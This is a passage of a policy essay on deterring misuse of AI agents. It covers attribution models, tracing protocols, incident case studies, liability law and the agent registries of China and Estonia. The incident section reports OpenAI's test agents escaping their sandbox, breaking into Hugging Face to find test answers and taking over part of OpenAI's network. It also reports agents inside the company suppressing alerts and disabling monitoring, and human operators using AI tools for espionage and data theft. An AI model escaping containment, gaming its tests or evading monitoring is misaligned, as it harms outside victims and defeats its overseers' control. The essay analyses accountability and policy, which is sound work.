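Errors also change how willing an authority is to punish. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this mathematically for cyberattacks between states. Several potential attackers face one defender, who sees only imperfect evidence of whether an attack happened and who was behind it. The model fits AI agents reasonably well if operators are treated as the attackers and the authority that sanctions them as the defender.

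The defender can miss an attack, see one that never happened, or blame the wrong attacker. In 1998 the US Defense Department traced intrusions into its networks to Abu Dhabi and at first blamed Iraq, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

An attacker in the model gains x from an attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against him. He attacks if x is greater than the amount by which attacking raises the chance of retaliation against him, which is the inequality above with S set to 1. The defender gains y from punishing a guilty attacker but loses 1 − y from punishing an innocent one, so she retaliates only if she thinks the probability of his guilt is above 1 − y. This threshold works much like a court's standard of proof. If y is 0.25, she has to be more than 75% sure.

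Wolitzky told MIT News that "imperfect attribution makes deterrence multilateral." The defender divides her suspicion among the possible attackers, so each one's behaviour affects the others. If one attacks more often, he becomes the obvious suspect, and the rest can attack more safely.

Baliga and colleagues show that some improvements in evidence always strengthen deterrence, such as reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks whose perpetrators the defender can identify correctly. The defender also deters more by missing an attack altogether than by detecting it with evidence too weak to act on, because weak evidence casts doubt on other cases. This is a reason for the tracing protocol to require more markers for a match, even though the search will then miss more agents. The model covers only deterrence, however, and a weak match may still help a victim if it helps someone stop the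 agent.

Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the newly detected ones are hard to attribute. In one of the paper's examples, Iran is the defender and has to be more than 75% sure before it retaliates. Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, but one type of evidence points to Israel with 76% certainty and another can come only from Saudi Arabia. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. Then Iran starts to detect the Israeli attacks it had been missing, but they look like Saudi ones:

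1. Evidence that used to prove Saudi guilt now points to Saudi Arabia with only 38% certainty, so Iran stops retaliating on the strength of it.
2. Saudi Arabia has nothing left to fear and attacks at every opportunity.
3. Some Saudi attacks have always looked Israeli. Now that there are more of them, Iran's certainty about Israel falls from 76% to 62%, and it stops retaliating against Israel too.
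4. Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

A similar problem could arise if providers began to find many previously unnoticed incidents but could narrow each one down only to a few accounts.

Deterrence can also suffer when the defender refines evidence that was already strong enough to make her retaliate. In another example from Baliga and colleagues, the United States retaliates two-thirds of the time when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers. This signal appears 75% of the time when North Korea attacks and 25% of the time when it does nothing. North Korea takes 25% of its opportunities to attack, so half of the signals are false alarms.

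American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, which they can find in a quarter of its attacks. The United States always retaliates when they find it, but only a third of the time when they don't, because an attack without the code looks more like a false alarm than before. North Korea responds by attacking at 33% of its opportunities. Marker matches could have the same effect on AI cases. If judges came to expect one, they might start to see a case built only on payment records and internet addresses as weak, even though it would once have been good enough.

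Both examples assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is, and that the defender decides whether to retaliate after seeing it. The defender can do better by committing to a policy in advance. Baliga and colleagues prove that every attacker then attacks less often or equally often. The best policy is harsher after some kinds of evidence but may be more lenient after very ambiguous evidence. It also concentrates on the attackers who are easiest to deter rather than the most aggressive ones. For AI agents, the easiest to deter would be opportunists who use their own accounts, since a slightly higher risk may change their minds.

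### What the protocol needs in practice

The first practical requirement is that the provider still has the logs. OpenAI keeps them for 30 days by default, which is ample for a freshly planted marker because the provider can search for it the same day. This default is less helpful to a victim who realises after four months that she was writing to an agent, and whose old messages are the only possible markers. If the agent's operator has a zero-retention agreement, there may be nothing to search. To find markers carried by meaning, the provider must also keep the text, or the model's internal data about it, ready for the classifier.

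Another difficulty is deciding who may request a search. Chocron and colleagues suggest law-enforcement agencies or commercial bodies that investigate on behalf of the public. Victims couldn't make requests themselves, which limits the number of searches and makes it harder for a stalker or an employer to unmask someone. But each provider would have to decide which bodies to trust. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that agents on the open internet operate with no central governing authority. One provider might therefore accept a police force's requests and another refuse them, and the police won't know in advance which provider hosts the agent.

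Tracing an agent this way also depends on providers cooperating honestly. Chocron and colleagues assume that they will, because a provider that returned false results or warned a suspect would face severe consequences. That is plausible for a large company with a reputation to protect, but the American phone companies that kept vouching for robocallers are a reason to doubt it for small ones. Even willing companies can take time to combine their halves of the evidence, as happened after the intrusion at Hugging Face.

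Each search also covers every customer who was active in the window, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with the case. Chocron and colleagues want clear legal rules on who can request a search, a record of every request, and a review by the provider before it reveals a name. They don't specify how strong a match has to be. The standard could reasonably be lower for warning an operator than for giving his name to the police, since a mistaken warning does little harm.

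Baliga and colleagues show in a model that giving a defender a weaker weapon can undermine deterrence, because she may use it in doubtful cases where she would otherwise have used a stronger one. Such mild measures could have the same effect, since police who could easily settle for a warning or a closed account might prosecute less. At present, though, the usual alternative to a warning is no action, so a mild sanction would probably add to deterrence.

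Finally, the protocol can deter only operators who have heard of it, so somebody would have to publicise it. This would be less risky than publicising most undercover methods, because Chocron and colleagues designed the protocol assuming that a hostile operator knows about it and may even know the whole pool of markers. He still doesn't know which markers are in use or whether the person writing to his agent is an investigator.

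Operators might not believe the publicity, since they can't check how well the tracing works. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender who attributes attacks imperfectly and can advertise her ability to retaliate, but can't prove it to attackers. It finds that such signals can deter an attacker in some circumstances. Published cases would be more convincing than announcements, but the protocol may produce few of them. Providers have to keep ongoing investigations secret, and if a case ends with a private warning, only the operator who received it learns that the tracing worked.

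## Four incidents: what happened to operators who were identified

Even a tracing system that always finds the right operator deters misuse only if the operator then faces unpleasant consequences. Four recent incidents give some idea of what happens to operators who are identified. OpenAI, whose models broke into Hugging Face without anyone intending it, now faces lawsuits and official inquiries and has changed how it trains and tests its models. The other three incidents were a spying campaign, a huge theft of Mexican government data, and Russian and Iranian propaganda. The people behind them intended harm, but the main sanction that providers have announced for such users is closing their accounts.

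### How OpenAI learned that it was the attacker

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability and tried to isolate the test environment from the internet. The agents got out through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

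OpenAI was both the operator and the provider, so it needed no identity check or court order to connect the agents with their owner. The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that this still took nine days:

- **11–13 July:** The agents break into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the intrusion.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected.
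- **19 July:** A monitoring tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems. Staff see no connection with Hugging Face.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face confirms that it has already replaced two of them because of the intrusion, and that the name of an OpenAI server appears in its own evidence.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.

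With that server name, Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI on its own, but it found out because OpenAI investigated and told it. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes a clearer example. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Two of them hadn't noticed, so they had no reason to look for an operator until Anthropic came forward.

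OpenAI had also missed chances to stop its agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents moving through the network, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

In theory, OpenAI should have been easy to deter, since it had a known address, plenty of money and a reputation to protect. But for a careless operator, b is only what he saves by skipping a precaution. Call r the amount by which he thinks skipping it raises the chance of harm. He skips it if

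b > r × p × S

Suppose that stopping a test would cost a company $1 million. If the company's agents cause harm, there is a 90% chance that it will be held responsible, at a cost of $100 million. Stopping is worthwhile if r, the chance of harm, is above about 1.1%. But if the staff estimate r at 0.1%, continuing adds an expected cost of only $90,000, and perfect tracing would raise that to just $100,000. This hypothetical company would become more careful if it learned that an accident was more likely than it thought, but better tracing would make almost no difference.

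### What followed for OpenAI

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a full record of what its agents had done and for computing power worth $100 million. OpenAI had agreed to neither by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. TechSpot reports that Delangue made these demands instead of suing for damages.

The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which the attorneys general of 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop this kind of testing until it could show that the tests were safe. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed both companies in October.

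The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had already sued OpenAI in September. LASST claims that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

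Both lawsuits are at an early stage, but OpenAI had changed its practices before either began. It stopped the test on 20 July, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model that was mainly responsible. It also paused one stage of training for its newest models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, and mentions "significant cost and delays".

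In June, OpenAI staff let the test continue after an alert. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever those models use tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Fear of liability may explain some of this, but OpenAI had other reasons to act. The agents had also taken control of part of its own research network, and the company was about to finish a more capable model. Its reputation was suffering too. Fortune (2026) called the incident a PR crisis that was costing the company millions, though it also reported that many people praised OpenAI for its openness. Nagin stresses informal consequences of this kind.

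It is less clear that the changes have worked. According to Boone, California noted in its complaint that OpenAI had reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Johnson (2026) wrote that month in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that hacks by escaped agents had become "seemingly routine". Some of these incidents may be older ones that companies found only because they had started looking.

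The lawsuits could also discourage companies from looking for intrusions by their own agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed such intrusions, and regulators then pursued both companies. If admitting an intrusion reliably leads to a lawsuit and keeping quiet usually doesn't, a company has a reason not to search its old test records. A higher S could then lower p, unless the law punishes concealment more heavily than the accident.

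### The espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations around the world. The Hacker News (2025) lists large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets. Some of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic made the campaign public in November and linked it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

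Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) credits the discovery to a team that investigates misuse of the company's models. A provider that finds misuse in its own records already has the account, so it doesn't need a victim's report or a search for planted markers. Detection by the provider is therefore the quickest way to find the account, but only if the provider recognises the activity as an attack.

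Anthropic banned the accounts and improved its detection of similar attacks. It is unclear whether prosecutors in any country have charged anyone. Anthropic attributed the activity to a group, and a criminal court needs individual defendants. Even if investigators had their names, hackers who work for a government can expect it to refuse extradition. An indictment might stop them travelling to some countries, which is a much lighter penalty than prison.

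After a ban, the provider also can't see what its former customer does next. The group could have given up, moved to another provider, bought access from a reseller or switched to an open-weight model. In each case, Anthropic would see only that traffic from those accounts had stopped.

### The lone operator in Mexico

From late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, an attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government organisations. The attacker gained access to about 195 million taxpayer records at the federal tax authority alone. The security company Gambit, which investigated the attack, believes one person was responsible. Claude Code carried out about 75% of the commands sent to the government's computers, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*.

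Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* reports that Gambit discovered the campaign because the attacker had left his conversations with Claude publicly readable online. This suggests that even capable offenders make basic mistakes.

Tracing should also have been unusually easy, because Gambit had whole conversations that a provider could search for word for word, so nobody would have needed to plant a marker. The provider would still have had to search before it deleted its logs. Gambit published its full report on 10 April, about eight weeks after the campaign ended, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. Gambit had delayed publication to give the victims time to respond, and could have contacted the providers sooner.

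Even so, Gambit's report describes the operator only as "a single unknown adversary", a phrase quoted in *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*. The police or the providers may know more than they have made public. His accounts may also have led to somebody else's identity, or to a reseller. It is unclear whether anyone has since charged him.

Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* reports that when Claude stopped being helpful, he asked ChatGPT how to move deeper into the networks and organise the passwords he had stolen. A ban by Anthropic alone would therefore have slowed him down but not stopped him. Using two providers also splits the evidence further, because each one sees only the part of the attack that went through its own model.

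### Influence campaigns from Russia and Iran

OpenAI has also banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, which try to sway public opinion while hiding who runs them. Such a campaign can use ChatGPT only to write text, with no agent acting on its own, but OpenAI could impose the same sanctions on an agent's operator.

A ban takes away the tool but can leave the rest of a campaign in place. For example, a campaign that runs a front research centre abroad and publishes articles under the names of invented journalists would still have the centre and its contacts with editors. Publicity might do more damage. An editor who learns that a contributor doesn't exist will probably stop publishing him, and building up a new fake journalist takes longer than opening an account.

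If the imaginary centre's local staff didn't know whom they were working for, their position would be like a straw registrant's. Anyone who traced the campaign through its public activities would reach them first. The people who gave the orders would be in another country, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether they had stopped, because a successful new campaign would seem to be someone else's.

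### What an account ban costs

A banned operator has to buy a new account and loses some work while switching. Suppose an attacker pays $200 for a monthly subscription and $30 for someone to pass the identity check, and the provider bans him every week. Over seven weeks, roughly the length of the Mexican campaign, he would spend 7 × $230 = $1,610. That is very little money for someone who expects to steal millions of records, and access through a reseller might cost even less.

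The interruptions might hurt him more than losing the accounts. An agent that loses its model in the middle of an intrusion may lose track of what it was doing, and the delay gives the victim time to notice. Bans are therefore useful for disrupting attacks in progress, even if the prospect of one deters hardly anybody. Chocron and colleagues list other steps a provider can take once it has found the account, such as limiting its use, preserving evidence and responding to a court order. Preserving evidence may be the most valuable, because a ban without it alerts the operator and leaves investigators with nothing to follow.

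Providers could make bans harder to evade by sharing information about banned customers. The Mexican operator would then have needed a second identity before turning to ChatGPT. But a shared list would also make mistakes more harmful. If a thief used an honest customer's account, that customer could lose access to every major provider at once. The list would also do little against operators who use a different stand-in each time.

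The same ban could ruin a legitimate company that has built its product on one provider's model. It can't reopen under a stranger's name, because its customers, contracts and bank account are tied to its own. Lawsuits can also hurt a company more than someone with little money. A court can order anyone to pay $100 million, but it can collect only what the defendant has, so for someone with $1,000 the financial part of S is at most $1,000. Kramer, who sent out the fake Biden calls, hadn't paid his $6 million fine three months later. A company such as OpenAI has income that a court can seize, and a lawsuit could also drive away investors who dislike uncertainty and employees who can work elsewhere.

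### When the operator meant to do harm

Once investigators know who deliberately used an agent to commit a crime, the law usually poses little difficulty. Johnson writes that people who profit from a hack can face charges even if software carried it out for them independently. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritize hacking cases in which the offender used AI, including AI agents. In the Mexican and espionage cases, the obstacles are therefore finding and arresting the attackers.

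There is no clear figure for how many people prosecutors charged with misusing AI agents in 2025 and 2026. Such cases are hard to count because the charge would usually be ordinary hacking or fraud, whether or not the offender used an agent. Without a count, nobody can estimate the last of the five links.

### When nobody meant to do harm

Accidents are harder to prosecute. Under the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he wouldn't consider a charge under the current law. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, also finds that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that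 Congress may need to act.

The law professor Paul Ohm finds this result absurd. He told a Senate hearing that the accounts of the incident would read like an indictment with a confession if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The lawyer Elimu Kajunju argues that the gap is closing anyway. He says the first company whose agents broke out could claim it didn't know they were capable of it, but after several such incidents that defence is no longer believable.

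Cohen and colleagues, who advise companies on white-collar crime, think existing law may be enough. One provision covers recklessness, and they argue that a company may be reckless if it disables the safeguards on a model built to find weaknesses and leaves it able to reach the internet. They cite Robert Morris, whose conviction an appeals court upheld in 1991. His self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further instructions from him.

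Their argument has a weakness, because the provision requires only recklessness about the resulting damage but still requires that the person "intentionally accesses" a computer without permission. Morris deliberately released his program onto a network of other people's computers, whereas OpenAI was trying to contain its agents. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

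British law may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the relevant act dates from 1990, and asks whether it should be an offence to recklessly or negligently release a system that could cause real harm online. Companies that only develop the model are even harder to prosecute. Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that convicting someone of helping a crime generally requires proof that they specifically intended to further it. This is difficult to prove for a general-purpose model because it has so many lawful uses. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also concludes that essential gaps remain, especially for developers.

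Plaintiffs have less to prove in civil cases. Since January 2026, a Californian law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. LASST relies on this law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But LASST combines it with California's computer crime statute, which covers people who "knowingly" access a system or cause someone else to, and removing one of OpenAI's defences doesn't prove that it acted knowingly. California's own suit may avoid this problem because it treats OpenAI's practices as a public nuisance, a theory that focuses on the danger to the public.

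*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that AI fits traditional liability law better than most people assume. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises Herbosch's position as a call for targeted refinements instead of an overhaul. He thinks the distinctive problems are limited to complex systems and to systems that benefit third parties. The exception for complex systems could be large, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of a very complex system.

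The gap in criminal law may matter less for deterrence than it appears. A civil court can take a rich company's assets after an accident, and a criminal court can imprison a poor offender who acts deliberately. Both kinds of law work badly against someone who is careless and poor, such as a hobbyist whose agent does a million dollars' worth of damage overnight, because he had no criminal intent and can't pay. Compulsory insurance would help his victims and give the insurer a reason to check his precautions before he starts.

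In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would make the companies behind AI agents liable when the agents hack other people's systems. Lopez (2026) says in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that liability can work when an agent has an owner, since California knew whom to sue in that case. But Lopez worries about agents that copy themselves to rented servers and pay for them with their own money, leaving nobody to sue. No one has documented such an agent yet.

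Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, sees a more immediate problem with California's law, which assumes that one company develops a system, another deploys it and a user directs it. When several companies' agents interact, the harm may not follow from any one company's decision, and a court would first have to work out which agent did what. Srinivasan wants governments to require the infrastructure for tracing agents now, before serious harm forces courts to improvise.

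## National registries for AI agents: China and Estonia

Two governments have begun to provide the kind of infrastructure Srinivasan wants. China has built a national system that ties AI agents to verified people, and in November 2026 Estonia's cabinet approved a bill for a much smaller one. With a registry, investigators could identify the person behind a registered agent without first searching several companies' logs. But someone planning a crime has little reason to register an agent in his own name, so the effect on misuse depends heavily on whether websites and companies refuse unregistered agents.

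### One agent, two government records

Yifan He and three co-authors described the Chinese system in their July 2026 paper, *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. They want a court to be able to learn who is behind an agent, while businesses that deal with the agent learn only that a verified person is behind it.

The system therefore splits the record between two government bodies. The Ministry of Public Security checks the person's identity without seeing the agent, then gives a reference number for that person to the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency. SIC registers the agent without learning the person's name, and the number connects the two records. The Ministry would give any other organisation a different number for the same person, so SIC can't use its number to match people with another organisation's files.

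Suppose a shopkeeper in Chengdu runs an agent that buys her stock, and a supplier later accuses it of fraud:

1. Before using the agent, the shopkeeper opens SIC's app, which redirects her to the Ministry's identity service. The service scans her face and sends SIC a confirmation and the reference number, but no name. She does this only once.
2. She installs SIC's connector, a piece of software, on her own computer. The agent has a private cryptographic key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which SIC registers. SIC then issues a credential confirming that a verified person is behind that key. For each further agent, she repeats only the registration of a key.
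3. When the agent places an order, the connector uses the credential to produce a fresh proof. The supplier's system checks the proof and stores it. The agent can also sign the order with its private key.
4. After the supplier reports the fraud, a legal authority takes the agent's identifier from the stored proof and orders SIC to hand over the reference number.
5. The authority then orders the Ministry to match the number to a name. Only the authority ever holds both halves of the record.

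Companies register in a similar way, except that the state's business register confirms who they are.

Splitting the record limits the damage from a theft like the one at Cyworld. SIC holds the agent records and the Ministry holds the names, so a thief would have to copy files from both to match names to agents.

But the supplier in the example can't find out who cheated him unless a legal authority takes up the case. The system's designers chose this because if victims could unmask operators, companies could do the same to collect personal data. If the supplier blocks the agent, he can't tell whether the next one belongs to the same woman. Her reputation among suppliers is therefore safe, which removes much of the informal punishment that Nagin thinks makes people fear getting caught.

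SIC can partly make up for this by using the reference number to cut off all of one person's agents. The next time any of them has to present a proof, the service will reject it. This is a heavier penalty than a ban by an AI provider, because the person can't get round it by opening a new account or creating a new agent. SIC is supposed to act only on a formal request from an authorised government agency, but the paper doesn't specify which agencies qualify or how the person could appeal.

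### Who built it, and whether it has launched

Yifan He is the founder and chief executive of Red Date Technology, a Hong Kong company that helped develop the platform and owns part of the joint venture that runs it. His co-authors work for SIC, for the registry that administers China's .cn web addresses, and for the body that holds company registrations. They declare these interests and are unusually frank about the system's weaknesses. Because the system is closed, outsiders cannot test it and have to trust their description.

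The public launch was due in the third quarter of 2026, but it is unclear whether it took place on schedule. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* predates the launch and contains no figures on registered agents or traces. Its authors intend to publish some later, possibly only as ranges, because part of the data belongs to the government. They have promised not to present a low number of traces as a success, since it could also mean that the system is new or that hardly anyone uses it.

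Even good figures would not settle whether registration deters misuse. Anker and colleagues could measure the effect of Denmark's DNA database because the police suddenly began registering far more people, without giving them a choice. In China, operators choose whether to register, so if registered agents cause less harm, the most likely explanation is that careful operators signed up.

### State access to the records

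The split between the two bodies does not protect anyone from the Chinese state, because state authorities can lawfully compel both, according to the paper. The law is the only barrier to an improper request from an authorised official, since no technical control would stop it. The person receives no notice when a trace succeeds. Each body can log its own step, but no inspector can currently combine the two logs to check how the authorities use the system, because doing so would give the inspector both halves of the record.

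The separation may be even weaker in criminal cases. The Ministry of Public Security also runs China's police, so an investigator may work for the ministry that holds the names.

A stronger design would divide a cryptographic key among several parties, making a trace mathematically impossible unless enough of them cooperated. Yifan He and his co-authors concede that this would protect better against abuse, but they say it would have meant rebuilding the national identity service, which already returned a reference number instead of a name. They also point out that the state would probably appoint the parties holding the key.

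The paper considers such a registry defensible in any country where people have more to fear from companies than from the state, and where courts really restrain the authorities who can trace people. Where courts don't, its advice is "do not deploy escrow here". It does not say whether China meets these conditions. It also states the harshest criticism of its own system, that it amounts to "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". It replies that registration is voluntary, that businesses never learn the person's identity, and that neither body can trace anyone alone. A single new law could make registration mandatory.

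Easy access to the records partly helps deterrence, because a trace that takes a year would deter few people. But people who have done nothing illegal may also avoid the registry if they distrust the authorities, which would make it less useful for spotting dishonest operators. South Korea's Constitutional Court had a similar concern about people with lawful opinions.

### Straw registrants and missing proofs

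The designers expect a black market in verified identities, because every earlier real-name system has produced one. A straw registrant has to scan his face only once, however many agents the buyer runs under his name. If he charges $30, anonymity for a hundred agents costs the buyer 30 cents per agent. However, all hundred agents share one reference number, so SIC could notice that one person has an implausible number of agents, and one order could stop them all.

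Another gap is that each service decides whether to demand a proof. The paper describes the connector as ensuring that no agent can bypass the identity system, but that can be true only for agents whose operators installed it. The system doesn't prohibit running an unregistered agent. Some harm, such as scam messages sent on an app that doesn't ask for proofs, would involve no identity check, so investigators would have to rely on payment records and internet addresses.

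### Estonia's agent code

Estonia started with a broader plan. The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) announced in June that agents would be able to act for people, companies and organisations within set limits. A user could let an agent view data but not change it, or prepare payments only below a certain amount. Prime Minister Kristen Michal said it had to be clear who was acting for whom, with what rights, and who was ultimately responsible.

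Ilves (2026) explains in *Built for Delegation*, a personal essay, that Estonia's plan would extend the arrangements Estonians already use to let one person act for another online, and would give agents neither new rights nor legal personhood. Some of the coverage had suggested that Estonia was about to give rights to machines.

By October the plan had shrunk. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster ERR, says that companies could not register agents at first and that each individual could register only one. The state would link the "agent code" to the person in a shared register so that authorities could check whom an agent was acting for. The government would see how this worked before going further.

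Liina Vahtras, the minister for economy and industry, argued that people already let agents read their email, check their bank balances and buy plane tickets with their credit cards, and that this creates risks the state should regulate. She said the code would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. Her examples are about protecting users from their own agents and from confusion over who did what, and they barely address people defrauded by someone else's agent.

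*Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах* ("Economy minister wants to speed up the law on AI agents"), in the newspaper Delovye Vedomosti (2026), reports that the ministry allowed 12 days for comments and that practitioners, public bodies and lawyers criticised the draft. The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, a technology company that helped design Estonia's digital state. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete and contradictory, warned that it could be dangerous in that form, and advised ministries not to approve it. By the deadline, only the State Chancellery, which is not a ministry, had approved it.

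Cybernetica's development manager, Arne Ansper, told ERR that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. He said an agent's means of proving its identity and signing documents would also have to be as strong as an Estonian ID card. If people gave broad powers to agents with weaker protection, the country's overall security could fall.

Ansper's point also matters for tracing. If an agent can state a code without a signature, a fraudster could use a stranger's code, and investigators who looked it up in the register would find the stranger instead. American robocallers could similarly falsify caller ID before phone companies began signing calls.

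The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November despite the objections, as an amendment to the Public Information Act, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). Delovye Vedomosti reports that the bill aims to separate a person's actions from an agent's, and to keep agents' actions safe, controllable and linked to a specific person. It cannot take effect until parliament passes it.

### Most of these schemes aim at trust

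Few proposals for agent identity are designed mainly to deter misuse. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus does not include deterrence among the uses of agent identity, and Chan and colleagues also want identity binding to help people decide which agents to deal with.

China's official standards are mostly about making agents work together. Li (2026) reports in *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* that seven national standards released in June cover how agents identify themselves, find one another, collaborate and use outside tools. Cao (2026) writes in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that the framework should cut costs and improve security so that more companies adopt agents. The registry has a more legal purpose. Its designers argue that victims can be compensated only if an action can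 be reliably traced to a legally responsible person, because a damaged reputation doesn't compensate them.

Similar work is under way at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* mentions an IETF draft for a directory in which agents could look each other up, much as browsers look up web addresses. It also cites a proposal by South and colleagues to extend OAuth, an IETF standard that lets one program use an account on another without the password. Their version would record a chain of delegation. If a traveller's agent delegated a hotel booking to a second agent, the hotel could trace the booking to the traveller and check that it stayed within her limits.

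Such a chain helps honest parties settle a dispute about who authorised what. It is much less useful against a dishonest operator, because it can lead back only to the account that started it, which someone else may have registered on the operator's behalf.

A scheme built for trust can still deter some people. Careless operators are probably the largest group it would reach, since they register like everyone else and want to avoid complaints. Estonia's decision to leave companies out of its first version is therefore a drawback, because companies run many agents and have assets and reputations to lose, as OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident showed.

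### Registration and the five links

| Link | China's registry | Estonia's proposed code |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the act | No change | No change |
| Someone traces it to a registration | Strong if the service demanded a proof and kept it | Depends on whether agents must prove that the code is theirs |
| The registration is really the operator's | Face scan once per person, but straw registrants can pass it | Code linked to one person, who could still lend it |
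| The operator is within a court's reach | Mostly, if he registered in his own name | Mostly, if he registered in his own name |
| A sanction follows | Courts as before, plus loss of all registered agents | Courts as before |

Estonia's limit of one agent per person could make it more expensive to use straw registrants, although the government has not presented the limit that way. A fraudster who wanted a hundred registered agents would need a hundred people, and paying them $30 each would cost $3,000 instead of $30. The limit would do little against a fraudster who can send all his messages through one agent. It would also inconvenience honest people who use different agents for different jobs.

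The registry mainly strengthens tracing, and only for agents that carry a credential. Someone planning misuse can avoid being traced by staying unregistered or by using a straw registrant. In the earlier invented example, misuse brings in 1,000 and a sanction costs 20,000. Let a be the share of that income he loses when services refuse his unregistered agent, and let f be the price of a straw registrant. Suppose either way of hiding leaves him with a 1.35% chance of a sanction, for an expected cost of 270.

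- If he registers in his own name, strong tracing leaves him 1,430 worse off, so he won't.
- If he stays unregistered, he makes 1,000 × (1 − a) − 270. This is a profit as long as a is below 73%.
- If he uses a straw registrant, he makes 1,000 − f − 270. This is a profit as long as f is below 730.

To deter the operator, services would have to refuse his agent almost everywhere that matters to him, and straw registrants would have to be expensive. If a straw registrant costs only 30, he will switch to one once refusals cost him more than 3% of his income, and further refusals will have no effect on him.

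How much a criminal loses when services refuse his agent depends on the crime. An agent that has to log in to a bank would be nearly useless to him if the bank refused it, but banks already check their customers' identities, so the registry adds least there. Refusals might barely affect an agent that sends scam messages to strangers, since the strangers don't ask for credentials.

### Can services refuse unregistered agents?

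Supporters of registries can argue that they work without universal registration. Once most honest operators have registered, unregistered agents deserve more suspicion, and a website can slow them down or cap their spending without blocking them. The Chinese designers expect operators to face more pressure to register as more services ask for proofs.

Whether services refuse unregistered agents depends on their interests. Suppose 100 unregistered agents visit an online shop. One costs the shop $50 in fraud and the other 99 bring in $2 each, so admitting them all earns the shop $148. If 90 of the honest agents then register, the nine honest agents still unregistered bring in $18 while the fraudulent one costs $50, and the shop should refuse all ten. Refusing unregistered agents makes commercial sense only after most honest operators have registered, but they have little reason to register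 until services start refusing. For a similar reason, American phone companies can't simply block unsigned calls.

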